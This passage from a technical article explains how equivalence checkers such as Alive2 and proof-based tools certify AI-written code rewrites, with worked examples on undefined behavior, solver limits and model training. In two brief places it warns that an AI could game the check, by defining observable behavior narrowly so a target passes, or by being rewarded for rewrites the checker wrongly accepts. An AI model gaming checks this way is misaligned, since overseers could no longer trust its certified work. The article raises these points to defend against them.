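# Can equivalence checking certify that AI-written code rewrites preserve behavior?

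## What "the same behavior" means when an AI rewrites code

Semantic equivalence checking means trying to prove mathematically that two programs behave the same way on every input they may receive. It is part of formal verification, which treats programs as mathematical objects and proves statements about them. For a long time, its main users were compiler and chip developers. More people use it now because AI coding systems rewrite more working software than anyone can read line by line, and someone still has to accept or reject each rewrite.

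Usually, a company has a working program and must decide whether to replace it with an AI-written version that runs faster, is written in Rust instead of C, or runs on newer hardware. A change like this, meant to preserve the program's behavior, is a *rewrite*. The original program is the *source* and the new one is the *target*. ("Source" here does not mean source code, the text that programmers write.) If the company switches to a target that behaves differently from the source on an input that matters, it has replaced a working program with a broken one and may not notice for months.

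AI systems rewrite code at many scales. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The New Compiler Stack*, reviewed 159 studies of language models in compilation. Most of their survey covers optimization, where a model rewrites code to make it faster or smaller, and translation from one program representation to another. Developers use AI for both. Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, reports speedups of 2 to 20 times from telling coding agents to optimize Rust code. At Anthropic, Wang, Attard and G. (2026), in *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks*, describe a sprint that shipped 3,000 changes with the company's model Claude. OpenAI has automated finding and fixing performance problems in ChatGPT. Ports, which translate a program into another language, are larger. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*,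 reports that agents helped move the software underneath GitHub's coding agents to 800,000 lines of Rust. Anthropic reports that individual developers ported ten code packages in one month, including a Python program that became 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend.

How much checking such a rewrite needs depends on whether the model chooses from a compiler's existing optimizations or writes the new code itself, a distinction Zhang and colleagues draw. If the model only chooses, the compiler makes the change, and a valid choice produces a valid program. Nothing guarantees that code the model writes itself is valid, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that every workflow using such code needs its own validation step.

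Reviewers often get less evidence than they might like, even for the claim that a program became faster. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis, 2026) compared 1,130 performance changes that agents proposed to open-source projects with 1,130 from people. Agents relied on benchmarks for 46.1% of their changes, and people for 57.2%; agents relied more on reasoning about the code without running it. The gap had closed by the end of the study period. In both groups, about half of the changes that reported some validation gave no performance figure.

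### Why passing tests leave the question open

The usual evidence that a rewrite kept a program's behavior is a test suite, a collection of inputs with the answers the program should give. A passing test confirms the behavior only for the input tested. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, roughly 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe.

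So testers try a sample of inputs, and their chance of finding an error depends on what fraction of inputs it affects. A handful of random tests will expose an error that affects half of all inputs, but a billion random tests have only about 5 chances in 100 billion of hitting one that affects a single input in 2^64. Good testers improve on those odds by picking awkward inputs, such as zero, the largest number and the empty list, but they can only pick the ones they think of.

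Even a thorough test suite can miss changes in behavior. In 2026, the team behind Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, used Claude to port it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The existing suite, which ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks on one Linux system alone, passed on every platform before the team merged the new code. The port still introduced nineteen regressions, breaking things that had worked before. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but mean different things. Nineteen is a small number for a port of this size, and the team has fixed them all.

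Compiler engineers have seen the same thing in a more controlled setting. LLVM, the compiler infrastructure that turns C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages into machine instructions, has a test suite of about 22,000 files. *Alive2 Part 1* (Lopes and Regehr) describes running an automatic checker, Alive2, over that suite when every test passed. The checker ignored the tests' expected answers and checked only whether the optimized code still did what the original did. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports an eventual total of 47 new bugs. The tests missed these bugs mainly because a test can check what the optimized code looks like without checking that it is correct. For example, a test for an optimization that turns division into a bit shift might look for a shift instruction in the output but not check whether the shift gives the right result.

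A proof avoids sampling by reasoning about all inputs at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² without trying numbers. Most such proofs use one of two kinds of tool. An *SMT solver* is a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, or shows that none exist. Here, the formula describes an input on which the target misbehaves. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, is software in which a person or an AI writes a proof, which a small *proof checker* inside the software accepts or rejects.

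Tests are still useful alongside proofs. They take little effort to run, a single failure is enough to reject a rewrite, and they exercise the real program on a real machine, including parts that a proof only assumes are correct. Anthropic's guide to migrations sensibly recommends running the suite against the original program to check that it passes, then against a deliberately broken version to check that it fails.

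### What counts as behavior

Before anyone can prove that two programs behave alike, someone has to decide which parts of their behavior count. Those parts are the *observable behavior*. If everything counted, no optimization could ever pass, because a faster program differs from a slower one in how long it takes. (Time can matter a great deal, in cryptography for instance, and most equivalence proofs leave it out.)

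Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, give a definition that suits whole programs. Their tool, R2C2, compares C programs with Rust translations that a language model wrote. They define a program's behavior as a set of *traces*. A trace lists each interaction with the outside world in order, with the name of the operation, the argument the program passed and the response it got, and ends with the value the program returns. The trace omits internal steps, so an optimizer can cut a program from a thousand steps to ten without changing its behavior.

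Other checks define "the same behavior" differently. Alive2 checks one function at a time, comparing its return value and the contents of memory when it returns. Mike Krieger, who ran the Python-to-TypeScript port at Anthropic, compared what each command printed and treated any difference as a bug. A certificate based on one of these definitions can be useless to someone who needs another. For example, if another program reads the rewritten program's log files, the comparison needs to include them.

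Ports raise a further difficulty because two languages may store the same data differently. C can store a list of numbers as a bare array, accessed through a pointer to its first element. The usual Rust counterpart, a `Vec`, is a record containing a pointer to an array elsewhere in memory, a length and a capacity, so the two layouts never match byte for byte. For each such pair, Kim and colleagues define an abstract value that both layouts represent, which in this case is the list itself. The source and target start with the same list, and the proof must show that they end with matching lists. Anyone who accepts the certificate therefore also accepts a claim about which C data corresponds to which Rust data.

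Whether a rewrite preserves behavior also depends on which inputs count. A *precondition* is an assumption about the inputs under which someone claims that the rewrite is correct. Bun's port from Zig to Rust relied on an unstated precondition. A helper in the old Zig code read bytes two at a time and ignored a leftover byte at the end, while its Rust replacement stopped the whole program if it met one. The two versions behave the same when the number of bytes is even, but some real files contained text in the two-byte encoding UTF-16 with an odd number of bytes. Bun used to produce a string from that text, and after the port it crashed.

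### Where to compare: source code, IR or machine code

A compiler translates source code into an *intermediate representation* (IR), a language it uses internally, and then into *machine code*, the instructions that a processor executes. LLVM IR is the main example of an IR. An equivalence checker can compare two programs at any of these levels, provided the level has a *formal semantics*, a mathematical definition of what each operation does.

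A manual written in English is not precise enough to define "the same behavior." Lopes and colleagues found that LLVM's reference document was vague about how `select`, an instruction that picks one of two values, works when one of the values has no defined meaning. They counted at least five possible readings, several of which were in use in different parts of the compiler, and the disagreement had led to wrongly compiled programs. Until that dispute ended, whether two functions behaved the same could depend on which reading was used.

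Reviewers can read source code, so it is the most natural level for them to compare programs. But comparing a port with its original at that level requires semantics that describe the behavior of both languages in the same terms, and Kim and colleagues found none for C and Rust. Researchers had developed the existing semantics independently, with different models of values, operations and memory. R2C2 therefore compiles both programs to LLVM IR and compares them there.

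The drawback is that the proof covers only the compiled versions. Compiling the same Rust source with different settings changes the IR, sometimes in ways that matter, as in one of Bun's nineteen regressions. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so its argument is always evaluated. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks almost identical, but the compiler removes the whole expression from release builds, the versions that users get. In this case the expression contained a call that added a file to a list the development server needed, so debug builds worked and release builds did not. A reader comparing the two source files could easily miss the difference, and a proof about the debug build's IR would not reveal it, because the call is missing only from the release build's IR.

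Machine code is closest to what runs, and comparing programs at that level also catches errors the compiler introduced. But the comparison has to be redone for each type of processor, and compilation removes much of the structure, such as types, that makes programs easy to reason about.

### Equivalence and refinement

*Semantic equivalence* means that source and target have the same observable behavior on every allowed input. This is usually the wrong requirement for compiled languages because of *undefined behavior*, the term for operations to which the language gives no meaning.

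LLVM has two kinds of undefined behavior. *Immediate* undefined behavior comes from operations such as division by zero, after which the language no longer constrains what the program does. The milder kind is *poison*, a special value that stands for a meaningless result. Arithmetic on poison gives more poison, but the program's behavior becomes undefined only if it uses poison where it needs a real value, such as to decide which branch to take. Poison exists to let LLVM produce faster code. For example, shifting a number by more bits than it has gives different results on ARM and x86 processors, so LLVM makes the result poison. An optimizer can then move the shift out of a loop and compute it early, even in runs that never need it, because an unused poison value has no effect. It could not move a division that might be by zero in this way.

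With these two notions in hand, the relation that checkers such as Alive2 prove takes three cases to state. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, set it out as follows. The target *refines* the source if, for every input:

- where the source triggers immediate undefined behavior, the target may do anything;
- where the source returns poison, the target may return poison or any value at all, but must not trigger immediate undefined behavior;
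- where the source returns a defined value, the target must return the same value, again without triggering immediate undefined behavior.

For programs with no undefined behavior and no random choices, only the third case is left, and refinement is the same thing as equivalence.

The definition in terms of traces says this in one line. Write Beh(P) for the set of traces that program P can produce. Then the target refines the source when

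Beh(target) ⊆ Beh(source).

Kim and colleagues assign the set of all traces to undefined behavior, so any target's traces are a subset of it, which is the first case above. Set inclusion is transitive, so if B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A.

Lopes and Regehr illustrate the asymmetry with two small functions. The first returns x divided by y. The second does the same, except that it returns 8888 when y is zero. Replacing the first with the second is correct because the first has no defined behavior when y is zero. The reverse replacement is an error because a caller may rely on getting 8888.

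Ordinary compilation has many such one-way steps. The C language guarantees integer addition only for results within a range that may be as small as −32767 to 32767. LLVM IR typically widens this to the full 32-bit range, and the processor then defines the overflowing sums too, by wrapping around. Each step defines results for more inputs, so none would be correct in reverse. A checker that required equivalence would raise a false alarm at almost every step. Lopes and colleagues judge that so many false alarms would make it impractical, especially since compilers deliberately use undefined behavior to pass facts about the program to the optimizer.

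Refinement also lets the target remove choices that the source left open. LLVM has another special value, `undef`, used mostly for memory that the program never initialized, which may take a different value at each use. If x is `undef`, x + x can be odd because the two uses need not agree, but x × 2 is always even. Rewriting x + x as x × 2 is therefore valid, but the reverse is not. LLVM has deprecated `undef`, partly because of problems like this, and both Liao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues leave it out of their semantics.

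The first of the three cases is the troubling one for someone certifying a port of old C code, because many C programs contain undefined behavior that happens to do what everyone wants with today's compiler. A proof of refinement places no constraints on the target for inputs that trigger this behavior. The AI's version may crash or return garbage on those inputs, and the certificate is still correct. Before relying on the proof, it makes sense to find out whether the source has such inputs and whether real users supply them.

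### One rewrite, worked through in eight bits

Whether a rewrite preserves behavior can depend on small details. For example, an AI might replace the expression x × 2 / 2 with x, where the numbers are 8-bit unsigned integers, which run from 0 to 255, and division discards any remainder.

Suppose first that multiplication wraps, so any result of 256 or more loses 256. For x up to 127, doubling stays below 256 and halving brings x back. For x = 200, the double is 400, which wraps to 144, and halving gives 72. The source returns x − 128 for every x from 128 upward, while the target returns x, so the rewrite fails on 128 of the 256 inputs.

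Now suppose someone has declared that the multiplication never overflows. LLVM expresses this with the `nuw` ("no unsigned wrap") flag, which makes the result poison whenever the true product does not fit. Dividing poison by 2 gives poison.

| Input x | Source x × 2 / 2, wrapping | Source x × 2 / 2, with `nuw` | Target x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 127 | x | x | x |
| 128 | 0 | poison | 128 |
| 200 | 72 | poison | 200 |
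| 255 | 127 | poison | 255 |

With the flag, the rewrite is valid. The source and target agree on the lower half of the inputs, and on the upper half the source returns poison, which any value refines. The reverse rewrite, from x to x × 2 / 2 with the flag, is invalid because it can replace a defined result with poison. At x = 128, the source returns 128 and the target returns poison.

A third version keeps the wrapping multiplication and adds the precondition that x is below 128, which allows half of the inputs. On those inputs, source and target always return the same defined value, so they are equivalent and the rewrite is correct in both directions.

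The same replacement can be wrong, right in one direction, or right in both, depending on the promise made about overflow, even though the visible arithmetic is identical in all three cases. That promise is safe if the programmer made it because x counts the days of the month, but if it was introduced during the rewrite, the proof establishes very little.

With 64-bit numbers, the wrapping version goes wrong only from 2^63 (about 9.2 × 10^18) upward. Tests built from realistic prices, ages and file sizes would never reach values that large, but an attacker who chooses the input might.

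### No checker answers for every pair

No tool can take any two programs and always report, eventually and correctly, whether they are equivalent. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that every non-trivial question about what programs do is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for all programs. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Whether a program behaves the same as a given source program is such a question.

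No checker can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Given any program P and a source program that always finishes, we can build a target that runs P, throws away the result, and then does exactly what the source does. This target behaves like the source if P halts, and otherwise it hangs forever. A checker that worked on every pair could therefore determine whether any program halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

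The theorem rules out a single method that succeeds on all pairs of programs, but other methods can still work on many pairs. The pair in front of the reviewer came from an optimizer or a translator meant to preserve behavior, so it is usually much easier to check than the contrived example above. The theorem also doesn't apply to some classes of programs. A function without loops on fixed-width integers has finitely many inputs and always finishes, so its equivalence to another such function is decidable in principle.

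Lopes and Regehr point out that the problem Alive2 solves is decidable in principle, because the tool follows loops for only a limited number of iterations. In practice, the problem is often still intractable and the solver runs out of time, commonly because of floating-point operations, division of wide integers, or complicated uses of memory.

A checker that must never approve a wrong rewrite therefore needs three possible results: a proof that the target refines the source, a *counterexample* (an input on which it does not), and no answer. The share of rewrites that get no answer depends on the programs. Liao and colleagues tried their tool, Trivet, on 148 small rewrites of LLVM IR, half of them valid and half invalid, and settled 147. Kim and colleagues checked 519 C programs against their Rust translations. They proved 486 translations correct and found counterexamples for three, leaving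 30 undecided.

A rewrite that the checker leaves unresolved may be wrong, even when nearly everything else in the batch has passed. The one rewrite that Trivet left unresolved was invalid. A single case cannot support a rule, but the same thing can happen elsewhere because a false claim has no proof, so a wrong rewrite stays unresolved if the tool also fails to find a counterexample. Correct rewrites that are hard to prove also stay unresolved, as do programs with features the tool does not handle. For an instruction it does not support, Alive2 substitutes a call to an unknown function. If an apparent counterexample depends on that substitution, Alive2 reports the unsupported feature instead of giving a verdict, so the reviewer can at least see why there is no answer.

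### What the person who signs has to choose

Most of the work of certifying a rewrite comes before any proof, when someone has to write down which behavior counts as observable and which inputs the target must handle. The AI that wrote the target is a poor choice for this, because it could make almost any target pass by listing few enough behaviors and inputs. For a library function, it may be enough to list the return value and the memory the function touches. The list for a command-line tool would include what it prints, the files it writes and how it reports failure.

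The level of comparison depends partly on that and partly on which semantics exist. Comparing intermediate representation (IR) works well for a port between two languages that share a compiler infrastructure, as C and Rust do with LLVM. It is less useful for a port from Python to TypeScript, because the usual tools for those languages don't go through LLVM. Developers of such ports have so far mostly relied on tests and comparing outputs.

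Proof methods that cover more cases take more work. A solver-based checker such as Alive2 needs no human help, but it works at fixed integer widths and covers a loop only up to a set number of iterations. Proof assistants have neither limit, but until recently they were too laborious for everyday rewrites. Liao and colleagues cite work in which the proof was ten times as long as the program. Language models have reduced that labor by writing the proofs. R2C2 took an average of 23 minutes and $2.91 per program.

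A certificate also depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the certificate to be valid but that the proof itself does not check. For Alive2, this includes about 23,000 lines of the tool's own code, the solver Z3, and the part of LLVM that reads IR. R2C2's trusted base excludes the AI that wrote the proof, because Rocq checks that proof, but includes Rocq's proof checker, the formal semantics of LLVM IR, the specifications of the library functions that the programs call, and the compilers that produced the IR and will turn it into machine code.

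## Checking short rewrites with an SMT solver, as superoptimizers do

Short programs without loops are the easiest to prove things about. Each instruction runs at most once, so a checker can go through the instructions in order and express the result as a fixed formula over the inputs. For a rewrite of a few instructions, an SMT solver can often determine whether the original and rewritten formulas agree on every input.

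### Searching for one bad input

The checker builds one formula for the source, S(x), and one for the target, T(x), where x stands for all the inputs. It then asks the solver for an x that satisfies the precondition and on which the target fails to refine the source. For programs without undefined behavior or random choices, the question is

Pre(x) ∧ S(x) ≠ T(x).

Solvers search for examples, so the solver looks for an allowed input x on which the target is incorrect. Any x it finds is a counterexample. If it reports that none exists, the target is correct on every allowed input.

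To handle undefined behavior, Alive2, the checker for LLVM IR, stores each value with a flag for whether it is poison. Lopes and colleagues split the refinement check into smaller queries, each covering one way that refinement can fail. These are easier for the solver and give clearer error messages. Before running them, Alive2 checks that some input satisfies the preconditions. If none did, no counterexample could exist, and every rewrite would pass.

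AliveToolkit, the project that publishes Alive2, documents an LLVM optimizer bug from early 2020 that affected a function on 3-bit numbers (0 to 7). The function negates its input and then, unless the input was zero, shifts the result right by one place twice. The optimizer dropped both shifts. Alive2 reported the input 5 as a counterexample. Negating 5 in three bits gives 3, which two shifts reduce to 0, but the optimized function returned 3. A reviewer can confirm this on paper without trusting the solver. A report that no counterexample exists is harder to confirm, and accepting it means relying on the solver being free of errors.

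### The average of two bytes

Suppose the source averages two 8-bit unsigned numbers by widening both to 16 bits, adding them, halving the sum and truncating the result to 8 bits. An AI proposes a target that skips the widening and computes (x + y) / 2 in 8 bits. The solver searches for a pair on which the two disagree and might return x = 200, y = 100. The source gives 150, but in the target the sum of 300 wraps around to 44, so the result is 22. The target's answer is 128 too low whenever the true sum reaches 256, which happens for 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs.

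A second proposal is (x AND y) + ((x XOR y) >> 1). AND keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers, XOR keeps those that are 1 in exactly one of them, and >> 1 shifts right by one place, which halves a number and drops the remainder.

| Expression | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| x | 11001000 | 200 |
| y | 01100100 | 100 |
| x AND y | 01000000 | 64 |
| x XOR y | 10101100 | 172 |
| (x XOR y) >> 1 | 01010110 | 86 |
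| Sum of the AND and the shifted XOR | 10010110 | 150 |

This works for every pair. A column where both numbers have a 1 counts twice towards their sum, and a column where only one does counts once. So x + y = 2 × (x AND y) + (x XOR y), and halving both sides gives the proposed expression. The result never exceeds 255, so nothing wraps. The solver proves that no counterexample exists.

A simple program could try all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit values in well under a second. Trying every pair of 64-bit values is infeasible, but the formula given to the solver keeps the same form, with longer variables.

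The checker always compares the rewrite with the source, even if the source doesn't do what its programmer meant. If the source contained the faulty 8-bit sum and the AI replaced it with the correct average, the checker would reject the change and report the same inputs, 200 and 100. It would accept the change if the sum in the source had the `nuw` flag.

### Bit-blasting, and why multiplication and division are slow

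To answer such questions, solvers commonly use *bit-blasting*. They replace each 8-bit variable with eight variables that are true or false, and each operation with the logic circuit that computes it. Addition becomes the method children learn at school, in binary. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the digits in column i and cᵢ is the carry into it, then

- the digit of the sum is xᵢ ⊕ yᵢ ⊕ cᵢ, where ⊕ is XOR;
- the carry into the next column is (xᵢ ∧ yᵢ) ∨ (cᵢ ∧ (xᵢ ⊕ yᵢ)).

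The solver then searches for true and false values that satisfy the whole circuit. It guesses a value and works out what follows. When it hits a contradiction, it records the combination of guesses that caused it and never tries that combination again. It stops when it has a full assignment, or when it reaches a contradiction that depends on no guesses, which proves that no satisfying assignment exists.

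The average is easy to handle this way. AND and XOR need one gate per bit, and a shift by a fixed amount needs none, because it only moves bits to new positions.

Multiplication is much harder. Long multiplication of two n-bit numbers takes n² AND gates to form the rows and n − 1 additions to sum them. At 8 bits that is 64 gates and 7 additions, and at 64 bits it is 4,096 gates and 63 additions. (Keeping only the low half of the product saves about half of this work.) The size alone would be manageable, but the middle digits of a product depend on nearly all the digits of both inputs, so guessing a few digits rules out very little and the solver finds contradictions late. Multiplying by a small constant is easy. For example, x × 3 is one shift and one addition.

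A solver can encode the division of x by y as a multiplication with an unknown factor, by looking for a quotient q and a remainder r such that q × y + r = x and r < y. Liao and colleagues single out unsigned division as an operation that makes bit-blasting particularly compute-intensive. When they ran Alive2 at fixed widths on 30 valid, loop-free rewrites, it timed out on 10.

Engineers usually respond to a timeout by reducing the bit width of the numbers. LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide* says that contributors to InstCombine, the part of LLVM that makes most of its short local rewrites, should include an Alive2 proof with each proposed rewrite. If the proof times out, the guide recommends reducing the width to 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and submitting the proof anyway if that doesn't help.

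This advice is reasonable for experts who will also read the rule, but a proof at 8 bits doesn't show that the rule holds at 64. For example, keeping only the lowest 8 binary digits of a number has no effect on an 8-bit number, so a checker working at 8 bits would approve removing that step, even though removing it is wrong at 16 bits. Under the guide, contributors should test width-dependent rules at an unusual size, such as 13 bits. The guide also describes an option that makes Alive2 assume that no input is `undef`, which saves time but can hide bugs. Anyone who receives such a proof as a certificate needs to know which width and options were used.

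### Superoptimizers and their untrusted search

Checkers like this have long been paired with programs whose rewrites nobody has reason to trust, such as superoptimizers. A superoptimizer takes a short instruction sequence and searches for the fastest equivalent one. The number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With a thousand instruction forms, there are a billion sequences of three and 10^18 sequences of six.

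Henry Massalin built the first superoptimizer in 1987. It searched instruction sequences exhaustively and ran each one on test inputs instead of proving it correct. *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it pioneering but "both inefficient and unsound."

Sorav Bansal and Alex Aiken (2006) kept the tests but used them only as a filter. They ran each candidate on a few inputs, which takes almost no time and eliminates nearly all the wrong ones, then checked the remaining candidates with a solver. Their tool also skipped sequences that differed only in trivial ways, such as register names, and stored its results in a database to avoid repeating work.

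STOKE, which Eric Schkufza and colleagues introduced in 2013, searches randomly instead of trying every instruction sequence. It starts from a program and makes random changes, such as swapping two instructions or replacing an operand. It scores each version by its errors on a set of tests and its estimated running time. It always keeps a change that improves the score, and sometimes keeps one that worsens it so that the search can escape dead ends. When a candidate passes the tests, a validator tries to prove it equivalent to the original. If the validator finds a counterexample, STOKE adds that input to the tests.

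Souper (2017) works on LLVM IR and uses the solver both to construct candidate rewrites and to check them. The solver finds an instruction sequence that matches the original on a few inputs, and a second query searches for an input on which the two differ. If one exists, Souper adds it to the set of inputs and repeats the process. Souper handles integers but not memory, floating-point numbers or vectors (groups of numbers that one instruction processes together). The more recent Minotaur focuses on integer and floating-point vector code.

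A language model can replace STOKE's random search without any change to the validator. A proof of refinement depends only on the two programs, so it is equally valid whether the target came from an expert, a random search or a model that invented its reasons for the rewrite. A poor generator wastes checking time on wrong candidates, but it does not weaken the proof for a rewrite that passes.

Superoptimizers are a less reassuring precedent when a developer trains the model on the checker's verdicts. The random changes that a superoptimizer like STOKE tries have no tendency to hit the checker's mistakes, but training rewards any rewrite the checker accepts, including incorrect ones. STOKE had a similar problem with its tests, because its search favored any program that passed them. It used a validator to catch the incorrect ones. A model rewarded for passing the validator needs another check.

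### What Alive2 covers

Most of the recent attempts to pair language models with a solver use Alive2. It handles integers, floating-point numbers, pointers, vectors, memory and both kinds of undefined behavior. It represents memory as separate blocks, one for each variable or allocation, and a pointer as a block number plus a position inside the block.

When Lopes and colleagues presented the tool in 2021, it did not support exceptions, function pointers, or conversions from pointers to integers. It supported 54 of LLVM's 258 general-purpose *intrinsics*, built-in operations outside the core instruction set, and modeled the special behavior of 117 of the 463 library functions that LLVM's optimizer makes assumptions about. AliveToolkit also warns that the tool may produce false counterexamples for optimizations that span several functions.

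Even with these gaps, Alive2 flagged 121 refinement failures in LLVM's test suite, though 15 of them came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that any outside tool would flag. The largest group, 43, involved optimizations that went wrong when an input or a constant was `undef`. By publication, LLVM had fixed 28 of the 47 bugs the team reported.

One of them involved adding four 8-bit signed numbers, a + b + c + d, with a flag that makes any overflow produce poison. To use a faster vector instruction, LLVM computed (a + c) + (b + d) instead. With a = 100, b = −100, c = 100 and d = −100, the source's running total goes from 100 to 0 to 100 and ends at 0. The target first adds 100 and 100, which exceeds the limit of 127, so it returns poison. The order of addition doesn't matter in ordinary arithmetic, so a reviewer could easily have approved the change. LLVM fixed this by dropping the flag from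 the target.

Alive2 is much less conclusive on ordinary programs than on small test cases. Lopes and colleagues ran it while compiling five ordinary programs, including the compression tool gzip and the database SQLite, and limited the solver to one minute and 1 GB of memory. LLVM's optimization passes changed functions about 24,400 times.

| Result | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 5,364 | 22% |
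| Found incorrect | 84 | 0.3% |
| Out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
| Unsupported feature | 12,840 | 53% |

Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. Most of the 84 failures came from a single faulty rewrite. LLVM had been turning "if x then y, else false" into "x and y," which is incorrect when x is false and y is poison, because the rewritten code still uses y in that case.

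Lopes and colleagues also tested Alive2 on 36 wrong optimizations that other people had already reported, and it caught 29. Two of the seven misses involved loops. The other five happened because Alive2 assumed that a function call never changes the caller's local variables, even if the caller has passed their address to other code. A "correct" verdict from that version of Alive2 therefore depended on this assumption, which real programs can violate.

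### A model trained on the checker's verdict

In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues used Alive2's verdicts to train a model that, like InstCombine, rewrites one LLVM IR function at a time to make it run faster. They started from Qwen-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card.

Alive2 proved 73.2% of the untrained model's outputs correct, but in 56.8% of all cases the model had returned its input unchanged. Only 16.4% of the outputs were both changed and correct. A proof rate therefore means little unless we also know how many outputs differ from the source.

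The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The basic score is

r = t × (1 + a × (1 + m)) + b,

where t is 1 if the answer has the required format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it correct, m is 1 if it matches InstCombine's output exactly, and b, between 0 and 1, measures how similar its text is to that output. A well-formatted answer without a proof therefore earns between 1 and 2, a proved answer that differs from InstCombine's between 2 and 3, and an exact match 4. The similarity term is there because an untrained model almost never earns the larger rewards and would otherwise have little to learn from.

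A model trained on this score alone produced correct output only 50.1% of the time. Fang and colleagues collected its failures, along with Alive2's error messages, and used them to train a fresh copy of Qwen to write a candidate, predict Alive2's error message, and then correct the code. As further training reduced the mistakes, this step became less necessary, and the final version leaves it out.

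In the last stage, imitating InstCombine earned nothing. If u is the source's estimated running time divided by the target's, a proved rewrite with u above 1 earned

min(1, (u − 1) / (U − 1))^γ,

where U is a cap on the speedup that counts and γ is greater than 1, which favors large gains. With a cap of 3 and γ = 2, for example, doubling the speed would earn 0.25 and tripling it would earn 1. An unproved rewrite earned nothing, and neither did a copy of the source.

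On 4,386 test functions, Alive2 proved 89.9% of the final model's outputs correct, and only 1.5% of all outputs were copies of the source. It found that 5.4% changed the function's behavior and 3.0% were not valid IR, and it could not decide 1.5%. The system kept the source whenever a proof was missing, so these failures lost possible speedups but did not introduce errors.

The model's average speedup was 2.30 times, compared with 2.39 times for InstCombine. The model did better than InstCombine on 20.1% of the functions and worse on 22.6%. Choosing the better of the two for each function gave a 17% gain over InstCombine alone. One function stored two zeros in memory and read them back as a single number. InstCombine left the memory operations in place, while the model's version returned 0 directly.

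These speedups are smaller than they sound because the baseline is code compiled without optimization, the comparison is with one LLVM pass instead of the full optimizer, and the times are sums of LLVM's estimates for each instruction, not measured run times.

The low undecided share also depends on how Fang and colleagues chose the functions. They excluded long functions and kept only those for which Alive2 had already proved InstCombine's own rewrite correct. On the five ordinary programs above, Alive2 reached no verdict on about three quarters of the changes. That experiment used an older version of Alive2 and covered every kind of optimization, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but someone planning to use such a model on a real codebase should expect an undecided share well above 1.5%.

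Fang and colleagues also found a couple of test functions on which Alive2 gave the wrong answer, probably because of its limits with loops. They describe this as very rare and point out that the reward did not encourage complicated changes to loops. A reward for faster loops would encourage such changes and could make these errors more common.

Tests would have been less reliable. Fang and colleagues cite LLM-Vectorizer, an earlier system that used a model to rewrite code with vector instructions. Alive2 could verify only 38% of that system's rewrites, and many that had passed their tests were wrong.

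### Finding rewrites that a compiler missed

A model can also suggest new rewrites for the compiler to apply, and each one that people accept benefits everyone who uses that compiler. These rewrites are *peephole optimizations*, which replace a short run of instructions wherever it appears.

LPO, a tool built by Xu and colleagues, extracts short instruction sequences from programs that LLVM has already optimized and asks a model to improve them. LLVM's optimizer then checks the syntax of each proposed rewrite and cleans it up. LPO drops the sequence unless the rewrite is shorter, is estimated to run faster, or differs from the original while matching its length and estimated speed. Alive2 then tries to prove the remaining rewrites correct. If a proof fails, LPO sends the counterexample or error message back to the model for one more attempt.

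One rewrite it found simplifies code that takes the maximum of an 8-bit number and 1, doubles it, and then takes the maximum of the result and 16. The first step is unnecessary because it only changes an input of 0, and the last step gives 16 whether doubling produces 0 or 2. LLVM had missed this simplification. Souper could not have found it because it does not support the maximum operation, and Minotaur supports the operation but still missed the rewrite.

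Of 25 missed optimizations that people had reported to LLVM, LPO found up to 22, Souper 15 and Minotaur 3. LPO's results depended heavily on the model it used. Over five rounds, the best, an early Gemini reasoning model, found an average of 15.6 per round, while the weakest found 1.2. Without feedback from the checker, the best model's average fell to 10.4. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far behind current ones.

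Xu and colleagues then ran LPO on and off for eleven months over code from projects such as Linux, OpenSSL and Redis, which yielded more than 800,000 distinct sequences. They reported 62 missed optimizations. At the time of writing, LLVM's developers had fixed 13, confirmed another 28 and rejected three, one of which was correct but would have blocked more valuable optimizations. With a small commercial model, searching 5,000 sequences cost about $5.40 in total and took 6.7 seconds per sequence. Souper, when allowed to add up to three new instructions, averaged 184 seconds per sequence and hit a 20-minute limit on 616 of the 5,000.

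The fixes that Xu and colleagues tested changed the speed of standard benchmark programs by at most 2%, which is about the size of measurement noise. A year of LLVM development made no significant difference on the same benchmarks either. After decades of work on compilers, there is little left to gain from short rewrites of ordinary compiled code. The larger speedups that people want from AI usually come from restructuring whole loops or functions, and those changes are harder to check.

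*Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) applies the same cycle to a different kind of rewrite, which postpones a computation until the program needs its result. A model based on Code Llama proposes the change, and the system accepts it only if it passes Alive2's check. If the check fails, the model tries again using Alive2's diagnosis.

### From one rewrite to a general rule

A rewrite found this way usually applies to one specific set of constants, and a compiler needs a general rule. LLVM's guide warns contributors against proofs that use a fixed number. For signed integers, "x / 123 < x" can be replaced with "x > 0," and Alive2 will prove it, but only for 123. With a variable C in place of 123, the proof fails until the contributor adds the precondition that C is not 1. (5 / 1 is not less than 5, although 5 is greater than 0.)

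Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, give this step to a model as well. One of their examples starts from

((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 → (x AND 94) XOR 53.

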